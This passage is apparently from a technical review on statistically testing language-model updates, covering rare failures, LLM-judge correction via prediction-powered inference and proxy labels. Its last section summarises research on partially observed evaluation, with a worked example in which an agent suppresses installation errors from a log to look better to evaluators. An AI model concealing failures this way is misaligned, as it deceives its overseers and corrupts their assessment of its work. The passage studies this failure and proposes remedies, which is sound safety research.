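Rare but serious failures need a separate test. If a new policy gives dangerous medical advice on one prompt in 500, its win rate falls by at most 0.2 points, which a test designed to detect 2-point changes cannot detect. Showing with 95% confidence that such failures occur on fewer than one prompt in 1,000 requires 2,995 answers with no failures. Prompts chosen to provoke the failure can reveal it sooner, but the measured rate applies only to those prompts.

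*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines these requirements in one rule. An update must improve at least one main measure by a meaningful amount, and the lower bound on every protected measure must stay above a small permitted loss.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a language model to be helpful, then test it separately for harm and accept it only if an upper bound on its average harm score is low enough. None of 30 trial runs returned an unsafe model, which is just enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the permitted 10%. But every candidate passed, so the experiment does not show that the test would reject an unsafe one.

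The harm scores also came from a learned model, so the theorem gives a high-confidence limit only on a proxy for harm. That limit is also on the average, which a few extremely harmful answers may barely change.

### Using the judge to save trusted labels

A judge can reduce the number of trusted labels without biasing the result. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The judge labels a large set of comparisons, people label a small random sample of the same kind, and the developer uses the sample to measure and subtract the judge's error:

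corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the large set − average of (judge's label − trusted label) on the small set.

Suppose the judge prefers the new policy in 62% of 20,000 comparisons. On the small human-labeled set, the judge prefers it 63% of the time and people prefer it 49% of the time. The judge overstates the win rate by 14 points, so the corrected win rate is 48%, and the update fails the test.

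*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased whatever the size of either set. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the human labels correct the judge's systematic error, and each extra judge label reduces the variance without adding bias.

For n judge labels and m trusted labels, with no ties, the variance is

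p(1 − p)/n + (disagreement rate − bias²)/m,

where p is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the new policy, and the bias is the difference between the judge's win rate and the true one. With trusted labels alone, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/m, where θ is the true win rate.

If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time and has no overall bias, the disagreement rate is 0.10. When the win rate θ is near one half, θ(1 − θ) is about 0.25. A 2-point margin at 95% confidence then takes about 740 trusted labels and 20,000 judge labels, compared with 1,691 trusted labels if no judge is used.

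A weak judge can make the estimate worse. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences only 68.34% of the time, a disagreement rate of 0.317. That rate is above 0.25, so the correction adds more variance than it removes unless the judge's overall bias is large. The developer can avoid this by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight below 1 in both parts of the formula, and the estimate stays unbiased if the weight is fixed in advance. But even with the best weight and unlimited judge labels, a judge with 68% agreement would reduce the number of trusted labels needed by only about 13% when wins and losses are equally common.

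These savings also depend on the normal approximation. The judge's error on a comparison can be anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of an ordinary label, so Hoeffding's inequality would require four times as many trusted labels, or 14,979, for the correction alone. A bound that uses the measured variance avoids most of this increase.

The small set of trusted labels must cover answers from both policies being compared, because the judge's error rates can change during training. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead corrects the result using the judge's true and false positive rates. A developer can reuse those rates when the share of correct answers changes, but not when training has changed the rates.

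### When proxy data helps experts train a policy

Expert labels can also improve training. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, ask when plentiful proxy data reduces the number of expert labels needed. In their example, student doctors provide many prescriptions and an experienced doctor provides a few. When two patients report morning headaches, the students and the experienced doctor all recognise that the cases are alike, but only the experienced doctor knows that the symptom needs further tests.

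In this example, the students' data can teach a model which patients are alike, leaving the expert to correct the treatment for each group. The proof requires four conditions:

- The proxy and the expert treat the same prompts as equivalent.
- Every distribution of answers that the expert would give to some prompt is one that the proxy would give to some prompt, even if it is the wrong one.
- A small number of dimensions, D, is enough to describe these distributions.
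- When the proxy responds similarly to two prompts, the expert's responses to them are not very different.

The developer then trains a model on the proxy data, freezes it, and uses the expert labels to train a small adapter inside it. The number of expert labels that the theorem requires grows exponentially with D. Without the proxy data, it grows exponentially with the dimension of a general-purpose description of the prompts, which is usually much larger. If each dimension multiplied the requirement by 10, going from eight dimensions to three would reduce it by a factor of 100,000. Both requirements are upper limits on the number of labels needed, so the actual saving could be smaller.

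Zhu and colleagues expect the conditions to fail for crowd workers without medical training and for raters who deliberately mislead. A judge with a strong length bias could also violate them, for example by treating a harmless headache and a dangerous one as the same prompt. The analysis assumes that the first stage recovers the shared structure exactly, and the 2024 preprint reports no experiments. The trained policy still needs an acceptance test against expert labels that were not used to train the adapter.

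### What the labellers cannot see

An acceptance test measures improvement as the labellers see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators observe only part of an agent's work. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose a working installation is worth 3, a failure with a visible error −1, a hidden failure −2, and no attempt 0, and that attempts succeed half the time. When the log is empty, the evaluator assigns a 20% chance to a hidden failure and an 80% chance to no attempt, so it values an empty log at −0.4.

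| Agent's behaviour | True average value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Makes no attempt | 0 | −0.4 |

Hiding errors looks best to this evaluator, although showing them is better. An acceptance test that uses the evaluator's labels would therefore favour an update that hides errors, and more labels would only increase confidence in the wrong result.

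Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a truly optimal one. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better and evaluators overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, evaluators underestimate the policy less, but it performs worse. For example, an agent may fill the log with details nobody wants to read, because the evaluator would otherwise doubt that a silent installation had worked.

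They prove that at least one of these failures must occur when training finds a policy that only looks optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look optimal. The apparent value minus the true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks optimal raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the average overestimate must rise or the average underestimate must fall. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

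Knowing exactly what evaluators believe does not always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Even unlimited comparisons can therefore reveal only the average value of these two cases, and some reward functions that fit all the comparisons still reward hiding errors more than showing them. In four small simulations, a learning method that took the evaluator's limited view into account found the optimal policy in three, while the standard method found it in none.

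A more direct remedy is to show labellers more, such as every command the agent ran, or to let them test the installed software. This takes longer, but prediction-powered inference can reduce the time needed by treating ordinary log readers as the faster judge and full inspections as the trusted labels. If the two agree 90% of the time and log readers have no overall bias, about 740 full inspections and 20,000 log readings would be enough for a 2-point margin. The correction would still miss anything full inspections cannot reveal.
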